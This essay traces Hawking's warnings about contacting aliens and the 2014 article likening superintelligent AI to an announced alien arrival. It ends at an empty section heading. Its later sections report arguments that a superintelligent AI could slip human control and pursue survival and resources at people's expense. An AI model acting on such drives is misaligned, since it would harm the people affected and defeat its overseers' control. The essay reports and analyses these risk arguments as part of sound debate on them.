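# Stephen Hawking's comparison of superintelligent AI with the arrival of advanced aliens

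## Hawking's warnings about alien contact, 1996 to 2010

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge. The public knew him for his book *A Brief History of Time* (1988) and for the synthesised voice he used after he lost his own to illness. In 2014 he and three co-authors published an article about superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They asked how humanity would respond if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, and complained that the response to AI was like promising to leave the lights on for the aliens.

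Hawking had already warned about meeting aliens in a lecture dated 1996 and again, to far more attention, in a 2010 television series. (His remarks at the 2015 launch of Breakthrough Listen, a search for alien signals, came too late to have influenced his comparison of AI with aliens.) The warnings are part of a dispute among astronomers over SETI and METI. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, only listens for signals from other civilisations. METI, messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, deliberately sends signals to possible civilisations in the hope of an answer. Hawking supported listening but opposed answering. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, dates the first METI transmission, aimed at Venus, to 1962 and notes that no policy yet guides or limits the practice.

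### The lectures of 1996 and 2008

In *Life in the Universe* (1996) Hawking defined life as an ordered system that can sustain itself against disorder and reproduce. The definition doesn't require biology, and he thought computer viruses should count as life. He divided the history of life into phases, in the first of which natural selection worked on random mutations for three and a half billion years. In the second, roughly the last ten thousand years, humans have also passed on information outside their genes, above all in writing. This is much faster than genetic change, which he put at about one bit a year of useful human DNA. He expected a third phase, "self designed evolution", in which people would rewrite their own DNA even if laws forbade it. The improved humans would go on improving themselves "at an ever-increasing rate", and the unimproved would presumably "die out, or become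 unimportant".

Hawking discussed machines in the lecture because of the distances involved in space travel. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip to the nearest star takes at least eight years, and one to the centre of the galaxy about a hundred thousand. He thought it would be easier to build machines that could survive such journeys than to engineer bodies that could. The machines would land on a suitable planet, mine it, and build more machines to send on to other stars. He called them a new form of life and said that they too could design themselves. They could eventually replace DNA-based life, he said, just as DNA may have replaced something earlier.

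He turned to aliens only after this. He asked why, if life starts as easily as its early appearance on Earth suggests, the galaxy is not "crawling with self designing mechanical or biological life forms". He suggested that life might be rare, might seldom become intelligent, or might destroy itself once it does. He preferred a fourth explanation, that other intelligent beings exist but have overlooked us. He therefore thought SETI, which had lost its funding, was worth supporting, but he wanted people to be "wary of answering back" until they had developed further. He said that meeting a more advanced civilisation might be like the original inhabitants of America meeting Columbus, and added, "I don't think they were better off for it."

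Hawking discussed self-improving machines that displace humans and aliens who ruin them a few paragraphs apart in the same lecture, but he did not compare the two. He came closest with the phrase "mechanical or biological" life, which allows that the aliens might be machines. He presented the machines humans build as emissaries and possibly heirs, and described their taking over with no particular alarm. He applied the Columbus comparison only to aliens. His aliens also gave no notice of their arrival, whereas the 2014 comparison depends on advance notice.

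Twelve years later, Hawking was less inclined to expect intelligent aliens nearby. In *NASA's 50th Anniversary Lecture By Professor Stephen Hawking* (2008), delivered at George Washington University, he offered three explanations for why we have not heard from aliens: life rarely begins, it rarely becomes intelligent, or intelligent life develops radio and nuclear weapons at about the same stage and does not last. He dropped the fourth explanation, his favourite in 1996, and now favoured the second, that primitive life is relatively common and intelligent life "very rare". The National's 2010 newspaper profile, *Stephen Hawking*, says that he answered "Probably not" in this speech to the question of whether we are alone. The transcript contains no such line, and he was leaning towards the view that there is no other intelligent life nearby.

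Hawking also used Columbus in this 2008 lecture, but from Europe's point of view. He said people before 1492 might well have called the voyage a waste of money, yet the discovery of the new world "made a profound difference to the old". He cited it as a precedent for a larger space budget, around a quarter of a per cent of world output. This is consistent with his 1996 remarks, because the voyage went well for the Europeans, who had the ships, and in 2008 he was talking about humans as the ones who would travel.

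### The 2010 television series

*Into the Universe with Stephen Hawking* began on the Discovery Channel in the United States on 25 April 2010. Leake (2010) reported its argument in The Sunday Times the same day, in *Don't talk to aliens, warns Stephen Hawking*. Hawking argued that Earth is unlikely to be the only place where life has evolved, because the universe has about 100 billion galaxies, each with hundreds of millions of stars. He expected most of that life to resemble microbes or simple animals. The programme's invented examples included two-legged grazers on a cliff face and flying yellow predators that preyed on them. But he thought a few species might be intelligent.

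Hawking based his ideas about what those few might do on human behaviour. He imagined aliens who had used up their home planet and now lived as nomads in "massive ships", "looking to conquer and colonise whatever planets they can reach". Moskowitz, in *If Aliens Exist, They May Come to Get Us, Stephen Hawking Says*, also quotes him as saying that they would exploit each new planet for material to build more ships and then move on. He supposed, too, that they could surround a star with millions of mirrors and collect its entire energy output. He thought trying to contact such beings was "a little too risky", and that a visit from them would go much like Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans".

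The nomads seem to have been Hawking's own idea, not a producer's. According to Leake, the project took three years, and Hawking insisted on rewriting large parts of the script and checked the filming. UPI (2010) also described him as closely involved in both.

The argument from numbers makes life elsewhere likely, but it doesn't show how near the closest intelligent species is. In 2008 Hawking had granted that an infinite universe must contain other life, while still judging intelligence very rare. His warning was that *if* aliens ever visit, the visit will go badly, which doesn't require intelligent life to be common. Most of the important replies addressed that conditional claim or the advice he drew from it.

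### Objections to the warning

Khan (2010), in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*, reviewed a dozen replies to Hawking that the Journal of Cosmology had collected, and found that few of the scientists questioned the premise that aliens probably exist. One astrobiologist was annoyed that a cosmologist was commenting on someone else's field.

The difficulty of interstellar travel is one reason to doubt that aliens would come to rob a planet. In Scientific American's *Alien horror*, the editor Philip Yam imagined a Mars with mahogany forests and seas full of bluefin tuna. A round trip would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would be cheaper to grow the trees and farm the fish at home. Reaching another star would be much harder. Project Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed probe to Barnard's Star, called for more than a hundred tons at launch for every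 ton of probe and a flight of several decades. An editorial published by The SETI League cites the project as a reason not to worry about interstellar empires.

The Mars example does not quite fit Hawking's nomads, who would carry nothing home because they live in their ships and would use a planet only to build more of them. But this does not explain why they would need Earth in particular. The physicist Chad Orzel, who otherwise took Hawking's side in *Hawking on Aliens*, called the idea of used-up resources silly, since a civilisation able to travel between the stars does not need Earth's resources to survive.

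In *Alien Invasion*, the physicist Paul Davies raised a better objection, about timing. Stars and planets existed long before the solar system did. If intelligent life is common and some of it wants other planets' resources, some civilization should have noticed Earth and taken it millions of years ago, when there were no humans to resist. Hawking himself had asked in 1996 why no aliens had come. On this evidence, I think the resource raid is the weakest part of his 2010 argument, though dropping it removes only one of the aliens' possible motives.

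Other critics thought the advice came too late. Shostak, in *It's too late to worry that the aliens will find us*, pointed out that television, radio and radar signals had been leaking into space for 60 years, and that the first episodes of *I Love Lucy* had already reached some 6,000 star systems. Aliens 1,000 light years away could detect such leakage if their antennas were a century or two ahead of ours. Only a society near our own level, which would be no threat, would detect a deliberate message but not the leakage. The physicist Ted Bunn similarly argued in *I for one welcome our new alien overlords* (2010) that finding Earth is the easy part for anyone able to reach and exploit it.

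Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, calculated that Parkes, a large Australian radio telescope, could not detect leakage from Earth's television broadcasts even from Alpha Centauri, 4.25 light years away. A listener 50 light years away would need about a square kilometre of antenna. They also considered deliberate messages such as Cosmic Call, sent from a telescope in Crimea in 1999. A similar telescope could read its contents only within about 3 light years, and the nearest target star was 32 light years away.

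Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, repeated the exercise for a wider range of signals. They assumed that listeners had an hour to observe and a radio receiver as good as the best Earth will have in the near future. Such listeners could detect mobile phone networks from up to 4 light years away, just short of the distance to the nearest star. They could detect NASA's commands to its spacecraft from up to 65 light years away, and the most powerful planetary radar from up to 12,000. Neither the commands nor the radar signals have had time to travel that far yet, and both are sent in narrow beams.

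Earth is fairly quiet to listeners like us, so Shostak's "too late" is an overstatement. But his argument was about more advanced listeners, and there it holds up better, because Billingham and Benford concede that a large enough antenna would find us. He overlooks the difference between being able to detect Earth and happening to look. Beaming a message at a star makes it more likely that someone there will notice. And even if Shostak is right on every point, he has shown only that silence is useless, which doesn't make a visit any safer.

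Billingham and Benford's practical conclusion was the closest to Hawking's. They recommended continuing to listen, which he had never called dangerous, and stopping transmissions until there is an international consensus. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking aliens theory doesn't scare planet hunters*, Mary Voytek, NASA's senior scientist for astrobiology, used the history behind Hawking's warning to argue for listening, saying it was how to avoid being caught unprepared as the Native Americans were. Her argument is compatible with Hawking's 1996 lecture.

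The most basic objection to the Columbus comparison was that human history is a sample of one. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) granted that human cultures have often suffered on encountering superior technology, but did not see this as a template for meeting entirely different beings. Davies called the comparison anthropocentric. He also claimed that a civilisation millions of years old would have overcome its aggressive tendencies, but the objection doesn't support that claim, since nobody has observed such a civilisation. Ian O'Neill, a space producer at Discovery News, told Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*, that there was "an equal chance" of meeting a friendly race. If one planet's history cannot support Hawking's pessimism, it cannot support even odds either. Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute was more careful, saying in the same report, "We don't know the answer."

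Some of Hawking's defenders tried to base the comparison on more than history. The biologist Blair Csuti, one of the dozen in Khan's report, argued that evolution anywhere selects for self-preserving behaviour, so visitors would put their own interests above those of the locals. B.G. Sidharth, another of the dozen, thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from the conquest, since disease, not advanced weaponry, had destroyed the native civilisations. If so, contact could be ruinous even without hostility. But Europeans and Native Americans shared a biology, so germs from one could live in the other. In 2008 Hawking had warned of infection from aliens whose life was *not* based on DNA, and their germs would be the least likely to survive in humans.

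### Sorting the outcomes of contact

Hawking described one scenario, and most of his critics responded with a different one. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) tried to cover the full range in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* They defined contact broadly, as any way in which aliens affect humanity, including detection from afar, and sorted the outcomes into three groups.

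| Outcome for humanity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | Learning that aliens exist; scientific exchange; help with poverty or disease; surviving a failed attack |
| Neutral | Aliens who hide, whom we fail to notice, or who are too far away; aliens who prove a mild nuisance |
| Harmful, by intent | Selfish aliens who attack or enslave us; impartial aliens who judge that the galaxy would be better without us |
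| Harmful, by accident | Disease; invasive species; being crushed in passing; a demoralised human culture; runaway machines |

Baum and colleagues distinguished intended from accidental harm. Hawking's nomads fit one of their scenarios, selfish aliens who want resources, which they thought less likely than it sounds. They reasoned that a civilisation growing exponentially through the galaxy would probably have been noticed by now, so perhaps such growth ends in collapse and the survivors are those that learned to live sustainably. They allowed two exceptions. A civilisation might recover from such a collapse and start expanding again, in which case it would probably consume Earth's resources before it next collapsed. A sustainable civilisation might also expand as fast as its limits allowed, and it would probably use up Earth and destroy humanity if people got in its way.

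They agreed with Hawking about the power gap, a difference in capability so large that the weaker side cannot resist or bargain. Humans have had radio for about a century. Any civilisation we meet has probably had its technology for much longer, and one that can cross interstellar space can already do something we cannot. The aliens would therefore decide how contact went, and humanity would almost certainly lose a fight. The objections do not undermine this part of the Columbus comparison, because it depends on the relative age of civilisations and not on how Spaniards behaved. It does not show what the stronger side would want, but that side could do harm without malice. In *The Other Kind of Aliens*, the writer David Brin (2010) summed up Hawking's reasoning with the image of an ant colony protesting against a parking lot.

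The table has more harmful entries than beneficial ones, but that is not evidence that harm is more likely. Baum and colleagues warned against that reading and gave no probabilities. They wanted a formal risk analysis, but conceded that it would be difficult because no aliens have been observed. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) goes further and argues that whether contact would bring net benefit or net harm is "fundamentally undecidable". Hawking claimed more than anyone can know when he wrote "I think the outcome would be", but not when he wrote "a little too risky", because one can reasonably avoid a risk without knowing the odds if the possible loss is large enough and the gain is doubtful.

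In a 2011 paper on alien contact, published three years before Hawking's article, Baum and colleagues listed an alien "unfriendly" artificial intelligence among the ways contact could accidentally harm humanity. Its makers might be benevolent but would have lost control of it. The machine would probably destroy humanity without hating humans, because whatever objective it pursued would be extremely unlikely to suit them. Baum and colleagues added that people might find it difficult to write a safe objective for a machine of their own, even with considerable effort.

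## The 2014 article and where its comparison came from

### Russell's talk at Dulwich

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compared superintelligence with an announced alien arrival in a talk a few months before the 2014 article made the comparison famous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says he gave the talk in November 2013 at Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. Most of the audience were retired people with no scientific background, and he used the talk to try out his worries about AI in public for the first time.

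He gave them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies, from an asteroid, a climate catastrophe or a pandemic.
2. Everyone lives for ever, because medicine has solved ageing.
3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

Russell chose the fifth, superintelligent AI, because it could settle most of the others. It would help people avoid physical catastrophes, and would give them eternal life and faster-than-light travel if those are possible. He said its arrival was analogous in many ways to that of aliens but much more likely, and that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say".

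He then asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had told humanity it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would not begin to describe the result, but called the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI "underwhelming". He finished by saying that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last.

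Russell published this account six years after the talk, when the comparison was already well known, so he may have tidied the wording in hindsight. But he gives the month, place and audience, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that the talk came first.

### The article

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), organised the article. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, traces it to the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that he and four others had just founded. The meeting took place at his house on 15 March 2014. The roughly thirty people who came broadly agreed that the institute's first big goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate, suggested starting with a newspaper opinion piece. Tegmark recruited Hawking, whom he knew, and Russell, whom he had never met. The New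 York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the article, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, put it at the top of the front page.

The article appeared on 19 April 2014 as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. The title plays on *Transcendence*, a film that opened the same weekend, in which a murdered AI professor's mind lives on in a quantum supercomputer and threatens to take over the world. In his book, Russell calls the article a review of the film, but it contains almost nothing about the film's merits. The authors mention the film mainly to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction is potentially "our worst mistake ever".

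They start with recent progress: self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and digital assistants such as Siri. They expect much greater advances in the coming decades. They write that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with much more of it, though ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. They then list dangers, starting with those that might come soonest. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and in the medium term AI might bring both great wealth and great disruption to the economy.

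On the long term, the article argues that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. It also cites the intelligence explosion, an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work would also design better machines than they could. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge later called the outcome a "singularity", a point beyond which prediction fails.

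Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but it does not establish how fast. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The whole process then takes less than two years, however many generations follow. If each machine instead takes *twice* as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten generations take more than a thousand years. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". The article makes a more careful claim than Good's, that an "explosive transition is possible".

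The article goes on to describe hypothetical machines that outwit financial markets, human inventors and political leaders, and that develop weapons people cannot understand. It says AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". The article's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why control might fail.

After describing the stakes, the authors argue that experts are not doing everything possible to ensure the best outcome. They imagine a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would probably not just reply, "OK, call us when you get here -- we'll leave the lights on", they write, but that is "more or less" how it is treating AI. They complain that little serious research is going on outside four non-profit institutes: the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre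 for the Study of Existential Risk, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

The authors had ties to two of the four. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The Future of Life Institute was Tegmark's own, and Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, records that it did not officially launch until 24 May. None of this makes the complaint false, but readers of the newspaper version would not have learned it from the author notes, which give only university posts, books and prizes.

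That version ran in The Independent on 1 May 2014, and its text differs only slightly from the Huffington Post's. The Independent changed the aliens' "text message" to a "message", stopped calling the institutes "small", and corrected the name of the Cambridge centre, which the Huffington Post had got wrong. The Huffington Post version ended by calling on everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to ask what they could do now. The Independent kept the call but cut the quoted phrase.

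### Who wrote the comparison

The headline in The Independent began with Hawking's name and continued with a quotation about *Transcendence* that appears nowhere in the article. The line beneath it credited "a group of leading scientists". Other organisations led with whoever was closest to them. MIT News described the Huffington Post piece as co-authored by Tegmark, and the Cambridge centre CSER put its three advisers ahead of Wilczek on its website. The billing is poor evidence of who wrote what, though it suggests whose name would attract readers.

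There is better evidence that Tegmark was the main drafter. Besides his own account, there is *Life As We Know It*, an earlier essay he wrote for the website Edge, which contains much of the article's middle section in nearly the same words. He argues there that "no physical law precluding particles" from computing better than brains exists, then moves on to Good, then Vinge, then machines "outsmarting all financial markets" and out-inventing and out-manipulating people. He also complains that people are "curiously complacent", a complaint that reappears in the article's title. Naff likewise says in *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview published that spring, that Tegmark had "rallied" Hawking and the others.

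Tegmark's essay doesn't mention aliens. Russell had made the comparison five months before the article came out, with the same phrase, "superior alien civilization", the same kind of advance notice and the same contrast with the feeble response to AI. He probably contributed the comparison to the article, but this is an inference, because the only sentence he expressly traces to his Dulwich talk is the one about the biggest event in human history. Neither he nor Tegmark says who came up with the line about leaving the lights on.

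No source shows that the comparison drew on Hawking's warnings about aliens. Russell was using it before Tegmark invited Hawking to take part, and neither Russell nor Tegmark mentions those warnings in his account of how the article came about. The warnings' references to conquest, nomads and Columbus do not appear in the passage. Hawking endorsed the comparison by signing the article and reprinting the passage in his last book in 2018, but the evidence does not show that he wrote it.

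The BBC still credited Hawking with Russell's words when it announced Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures, the first of which was titled *The Biggest Event in Human History*. It quoted the line about the biggest event as something Hawking had said in 2014.

In an early online discussion of the article, one commenter complained that it contained little argument. Another replied that it was an argument from authority, which was all anyone could expect in six paragraphs. A former Berkeley student discounted the three physicists as well outside their field and was startled to see Russell's name. The student's reading of the list seems right. Hawking's fame brought the article attention, but Russell was the only one of the four who worked in AI professionally.

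### The argument from neglect

The article presents the comparison as a joke, but there is an argument in it, which can be set out in five premises:

1. Superintelligence may well arrive within a few decades.
2. Its arrival could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.
3. What people do beforehand can make a good outcome more likely.
4. People should prepare seriously, and well in advance, for any event of which the first three premises are true.
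5. People are doing very little serious preparation for superintelligence.

It follows that people are neglecting superintelligence and should do more about it. The comparison with aliens supports the fourth premise. Almost anyone would accept that premise about aliens, and the authors ask the reader to accept it about superintelligence too.

The argument doesn't require the aliens to be hostile. Even if their message had included a promise of peace that everyone believed, governments would still have to decide who should speak for humanity, how to guard against disease and who should have access to the visitors' technology, and thirty years would not seem too long to prepare. The argument fails only if preparation makes no difference, either because things will go well whatever people do or because disaster is already certain. By contrast, Hawking's Columbus comparison is a prediction that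 the meeting will go badly for the weaker side.

An AI could also harm people without malice, like the runaway alien machine that Baum and colleagues imagined in 2011. In his slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell lists "spontaneous malevolence" among the misconceptions about AI risk. He adds that a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and acquires more resources, so a badly chosen goal can bring it into conflict with people. This explains why people might lose control of AI, which the 2014 article did not.

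Some commenters in the same online discussion addressed the third premise. One took the aliens literally and proposed using the decades of notice to build a friendly superintelligence, which could deal with the visitors or send probes carrying copies of humanity to galaxies beyond their reach. Another objected that the aliens would have far older and stronger superintelligences of their own. The best reply was that preparation is worthwhile if it leaves people better off than spending the same resources on something else, such as enjoying the time they had left, even if it doesn't defeat the aliens. By the same standard, research on the AI problem can be worth doing even if it isn't guaranteed to solve it.

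The fifth premise went out of date first. In January 2015 Tegmark's institute brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. The conference led to an open letter calling for AI that is beneficial as well as capable, which more than eight thousand people eventually signed. Tegmark says the article set off a wave of press coverage that lasted for the rest of 2014, though he concedes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that autumn, added to it.

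### The missing announcement

The aliens announce that they are coming and say roughly when. They are in a position to know, so the first premise is close to certain in their case. Nobody has sent such a message about AI, and in 2014 some prominent experts denied that anything was on its way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark that December that he was 100 per cent sure human-level AI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked whether he meant 99 per cent, Brooks said no. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, likened fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If Brooks and Ng were right, it was reasonable not to prepare.

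Russell answered that experts are bad at ruling things out. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's Times, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reply to anyone who claims 100 per cent certainty, but it is a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong, and it doesn't show how often confident experts are right. It also shows that a breakthrough can leave some time to prepare, since twelve years passed between Szilard's walk and Hiroshima.

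Russell did not claim to know when superintelligence would arrive. The NZ Herald reports that he guessed it would come within his children's lifetimes but admitted he was probably wrong. In *Human Compatible*, he thought it quite unlikely within the next few years. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he said that the threat "feels quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier.

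The argument can hold even when the date is quite uncertain, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000,000 units and preparing would cost 100. Suppose also that, if the arrival happens, preparing lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. The expected benefit of preparing is then the probability of arrival × 0.01 × 1,000,000.

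| Probability of arrival | Expected benefit | Benefit for each unit spent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the aliens' announcement) | 10,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |

The benefit is proportional to the probability of arrival. With a one in ten chance, the programme returns a tenth of what it would if arrival were certain, which is still ten times its cost. It breaks even at 1 per cent and loses money below that. The break-even point depends on the numbers chosen, and the one-point reduction in danger is the hardest of them to defend. If research done decades early reduces the danger by only a hundredth as much, the programme only breaks even when arrival is certain.

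In his essay for Edge, Tegmark had proposed a simpler rule, that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in our lifetime, we should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. There is no reason for the two percentages to match. Applied consistently, the rule would have a country spend all of its GDP on an event that was certain. It also takes no account of how much good the money would do, which matters as much as the probability. The article sensibly left the rule out and asked only for more than a handful of institutes.

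An uncertain date also makes it harder to know when to start, because people who start too early may prepare for the wrong sort of machine. Russell argues in his slides for starting early anyway, because commercial and military momentum will only grow, and because professional standards take time to develop and global regulation takes even longer. His argument is more persuasive for institutions than for technical work, which may depend on details of machines that nobody has yet designed.

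### An arrival that people build

Russell pointed out the other big difference at Dulwich, which is that superintelligence will exist only if someone builds it, whereas aliens would come whatever people did. In most ways this strengthens the argument. People can't choose the aliens' goals, but they can work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals agree with what people want. They could also build more slowly, or not at all. This makes the third premise easier to accept for AI than for aliens, and the neglect harder to excuse.

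But the comparison also hides some of those choices. If a civilisation is already on its way, people can only decide how to receive it. The article likewise discusses how to improve the chances of a good outcome, but not whether to go ahead with developing AI. Russell says explicitly in his slides that the goal is to make sure the results of AI research are beneficial, not to stop it. Anyone who thinks stopping is possible and desirable should find the alien message misleading, because it implies that the arrival can't be prevented.

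An objection from the opposite side is that AI needs much less special preparation than an alien visit. Engineers who build something in stages can test and correct each version before they make the next, so some preparation is part of the ordinary work of building. Aliens would arrive fully developed, with no earlier versions for us to test. On this view, a shortage of dedicated institutes in 2014 does not prove that the people building AI were neglecting the problem.

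The strength of this objection depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. If each generation of machines takes years, people can learn from one before the next arrives, and the comparison with a sudden arrival is poor. If many generations pass in a few months, the last machine may be nearly as unfamiliar to its makers as a visitor would be. Tegmark had already written in his essay that the speed of the change would help decide whether people saw the new beings as their descendants or their conquerors. He thought few people would mind if humankind slowly became more intelligent over thousands of years.

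AI is also being built by competing groups, whereas the aliens' message would reach everyone at once, from outside, and would give rival governments a reason to cooperate. The article attributes progress in AI to an "IT arms race" backed by unprecedented investment. A competitor who slows down to prepare may lose ground to the others, so people can fail to prepare for superintelligence even when each of them takes it seriously.

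## Bacteria, ants and aliens in Hawking's later warnings, 2015 to 2018

### The Breakthrough Listen launch

On 20 July 2015, fifteen months after the article on superintelligence, Hawking helped launch Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year search for signals from other civilisations, at the Royal Society in London. Yuri Milner, a technology investor and former physicist, was funding it with $100 million. Breakthrough Initiatives' *Yuri Milner and Stephen Hawking Announce $100 Million Breakthrough Initiative* (2015) lists the targets: the million nearest stars, the centre and plane of the Milky Way, and the 100 nearest galaxies. Two large radio telescopes would do most of the searching, and a third telescope would look for laser light. Milner also announced Breakthrough Message, a competition with $1 million in prizes for messages that could represent humanity, but said that this was "not a commitment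 to send messages".

In his speech, which Breakthrough Initiatives also published, Hawking wholeheartedly supported the search and ended with the words "We must know." He had also recorded answers to some journalists' questions. Much as he had in 2008, he thought life elsewhere was quite likely but intelligence was "a great unknown". He also thought that even a search that found nothing would be interesting.

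Hawking was asked why people should avoid contact with aliens, which he had once called a really bad idea. According to Scientific American's transcript of the event, *Betting Lots of Quatloos on the Search for Alien Civilizations, Part 2*, he answered that humans had often been disastrous for less intelligent organisms, and advanced civilisations for those with primitive technology. A civilisation reading one of our messages could be billions of years ahead, he said, and "may not see us as any more valuable than we see bacteria".

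In his 2010 television series, Hawking described alien nomads who wanted Earth's materials, a motive his critics found the hardest part of the story to believe. The civilisation in his 2015 answer wants nothing in particular, but is dangerous because it is powerful and doesn't care about us.

The answer also explains how he could support listening for alien signals but oppose replying to them. He was worried about a civilisation reading one of our messages and learning that somebody is here, and listening with a radio telescope doesn't send a message.

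Listening carries some risk. Baum and colleagues pointed out that a malicious broadcaster could send something that works like a computer virus, or persuade people to build a dangerous device. *The Search for Technosignatures* cites an argument by Vakoch that other civilisations may not transmit until somebody contacts them first. Two civilisations that both took Hawking's advice would never talk, though either might still pick up the other's stray signals.

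The project's astronomers agreed with Hawking about not transmitting, but mostly for other reasons. Frank Drake, who ran the first modern search in 1960, said they did not particularly fear contact but saw no point in frightening people who did. He objected mainly because transmitting would waste money. The nearest civilisation is probably at least 100 light years away, so a reply would take at least 200 years, and he expected listening to find other civilisations by then. Unlike Hawking, he was happy to reply to a nearby civilisation once astronomers had studied it.

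A Financial Times reporter then asked the panel to address Hawking's fears. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and the chair of the project's advisory committee, said he did not share them at all. He suspected that any aliens that existed already knew about us and might have been watching Earth for a very long time. He added that they might be nothing like us, since our own intelligence might become AI, "which is inorganic and may spread through the galaxy and beyond". Hawking did not mention AI in his speech or his answers.

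*How Stephen Hawking Got It Wrong*, a 2024 conference abstract, supports Rees by pointing out that microbes have been changing Earth's atmosphere for two billion years, and that advanced aliens could detect this from afar. It also blames omission bias, the tendency to assume that doing nothing is safer than doing something. If Rees is right, any aliens who have known about Earth for long have left it alone, which is mildly reassuring. But an altered atmosphere would reveal only that Earth has life, while a message would reveal a species with radio telescopes, which Earth has had for only about a century.

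Hawking repeated his advice in *Stephen Hawking's Favorite Places*, a 25-minute online film. The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?* covered the film on its release in September 2016. One of the places was Gliese 832c, a planet about 16 light years away. IFLScience's *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Be Wary About Contacting Aliens* quotes him as saying that if intelligent life has evolved there, "we should be able to hear it". He said we might one day receive a signal from such a planet but should be wary of answering, and he brought up Columbus again. If the aliens aimed that signal at Earth, they may already suspect that someone lives here, so silence would protect us less.

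### The ant comparison

On 27 July 2015, a week after the launch, Reddit's science forum began collecting questions for Hawking. His answers were up by 8 October, according to the archived thread, *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023). UPI (2015) reported them that day, and its wording of the ant comparison matches the full text in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, which Tegmark (2015) posted four days later.

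Hawking made the comparison in reply to a teacher of AI whose classes always led to "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher told students that software has no motives or evil morality, and that the real danger is unpredictable behaviour in code nobody fully understands. Hawking mostly agreed. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared such an AI to someone running a hydroelectric project, who need not be "an evil ant-hater" to flood a valley with an anthill in it.

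Ants had already appeared in discussions of Hawking's views on aliens. Brin had used the image of an ant colony and a parking lot in 2010, and Calla Cofield, reporting on the Breakthrough launch, wrote that Hawking feared aliens might wipe us out as a human might wipe out a colony of ants. That comparison was Cofield's, as Hawking spoke of bacteria at the launch and used ants when discussing AI on Reddit.

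The 2014 article warned that people might lose control of AI but did not explain why. The ant comparison partly explains this by showing how a machine could do great harm without turning against anyone. It does not explain why a machine's projects would get in our way, and another questioner, a biologist, pressed Hawking on this point. The biologist wrote that living things compete for resources because natural selection has favoured those that do, and that there is no reason to expect the same of an AI.

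Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's point, which Russell also makes in his slides, that survival and extra resources help with almost any goal. This could cause problems for "humans whose resources get taken away". This argument has an advantage over Hawking's 2010 one about alien nomads because it doesn't depend on the AI having run out of anything.

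Hawking also warned against trusting anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in our lifetimes. He repeated the argument from neglect, this time without mentioning aliens. Making such AI beneficial might take decades, so he wanted the research to start right away "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

### The 2016 speech and the last book

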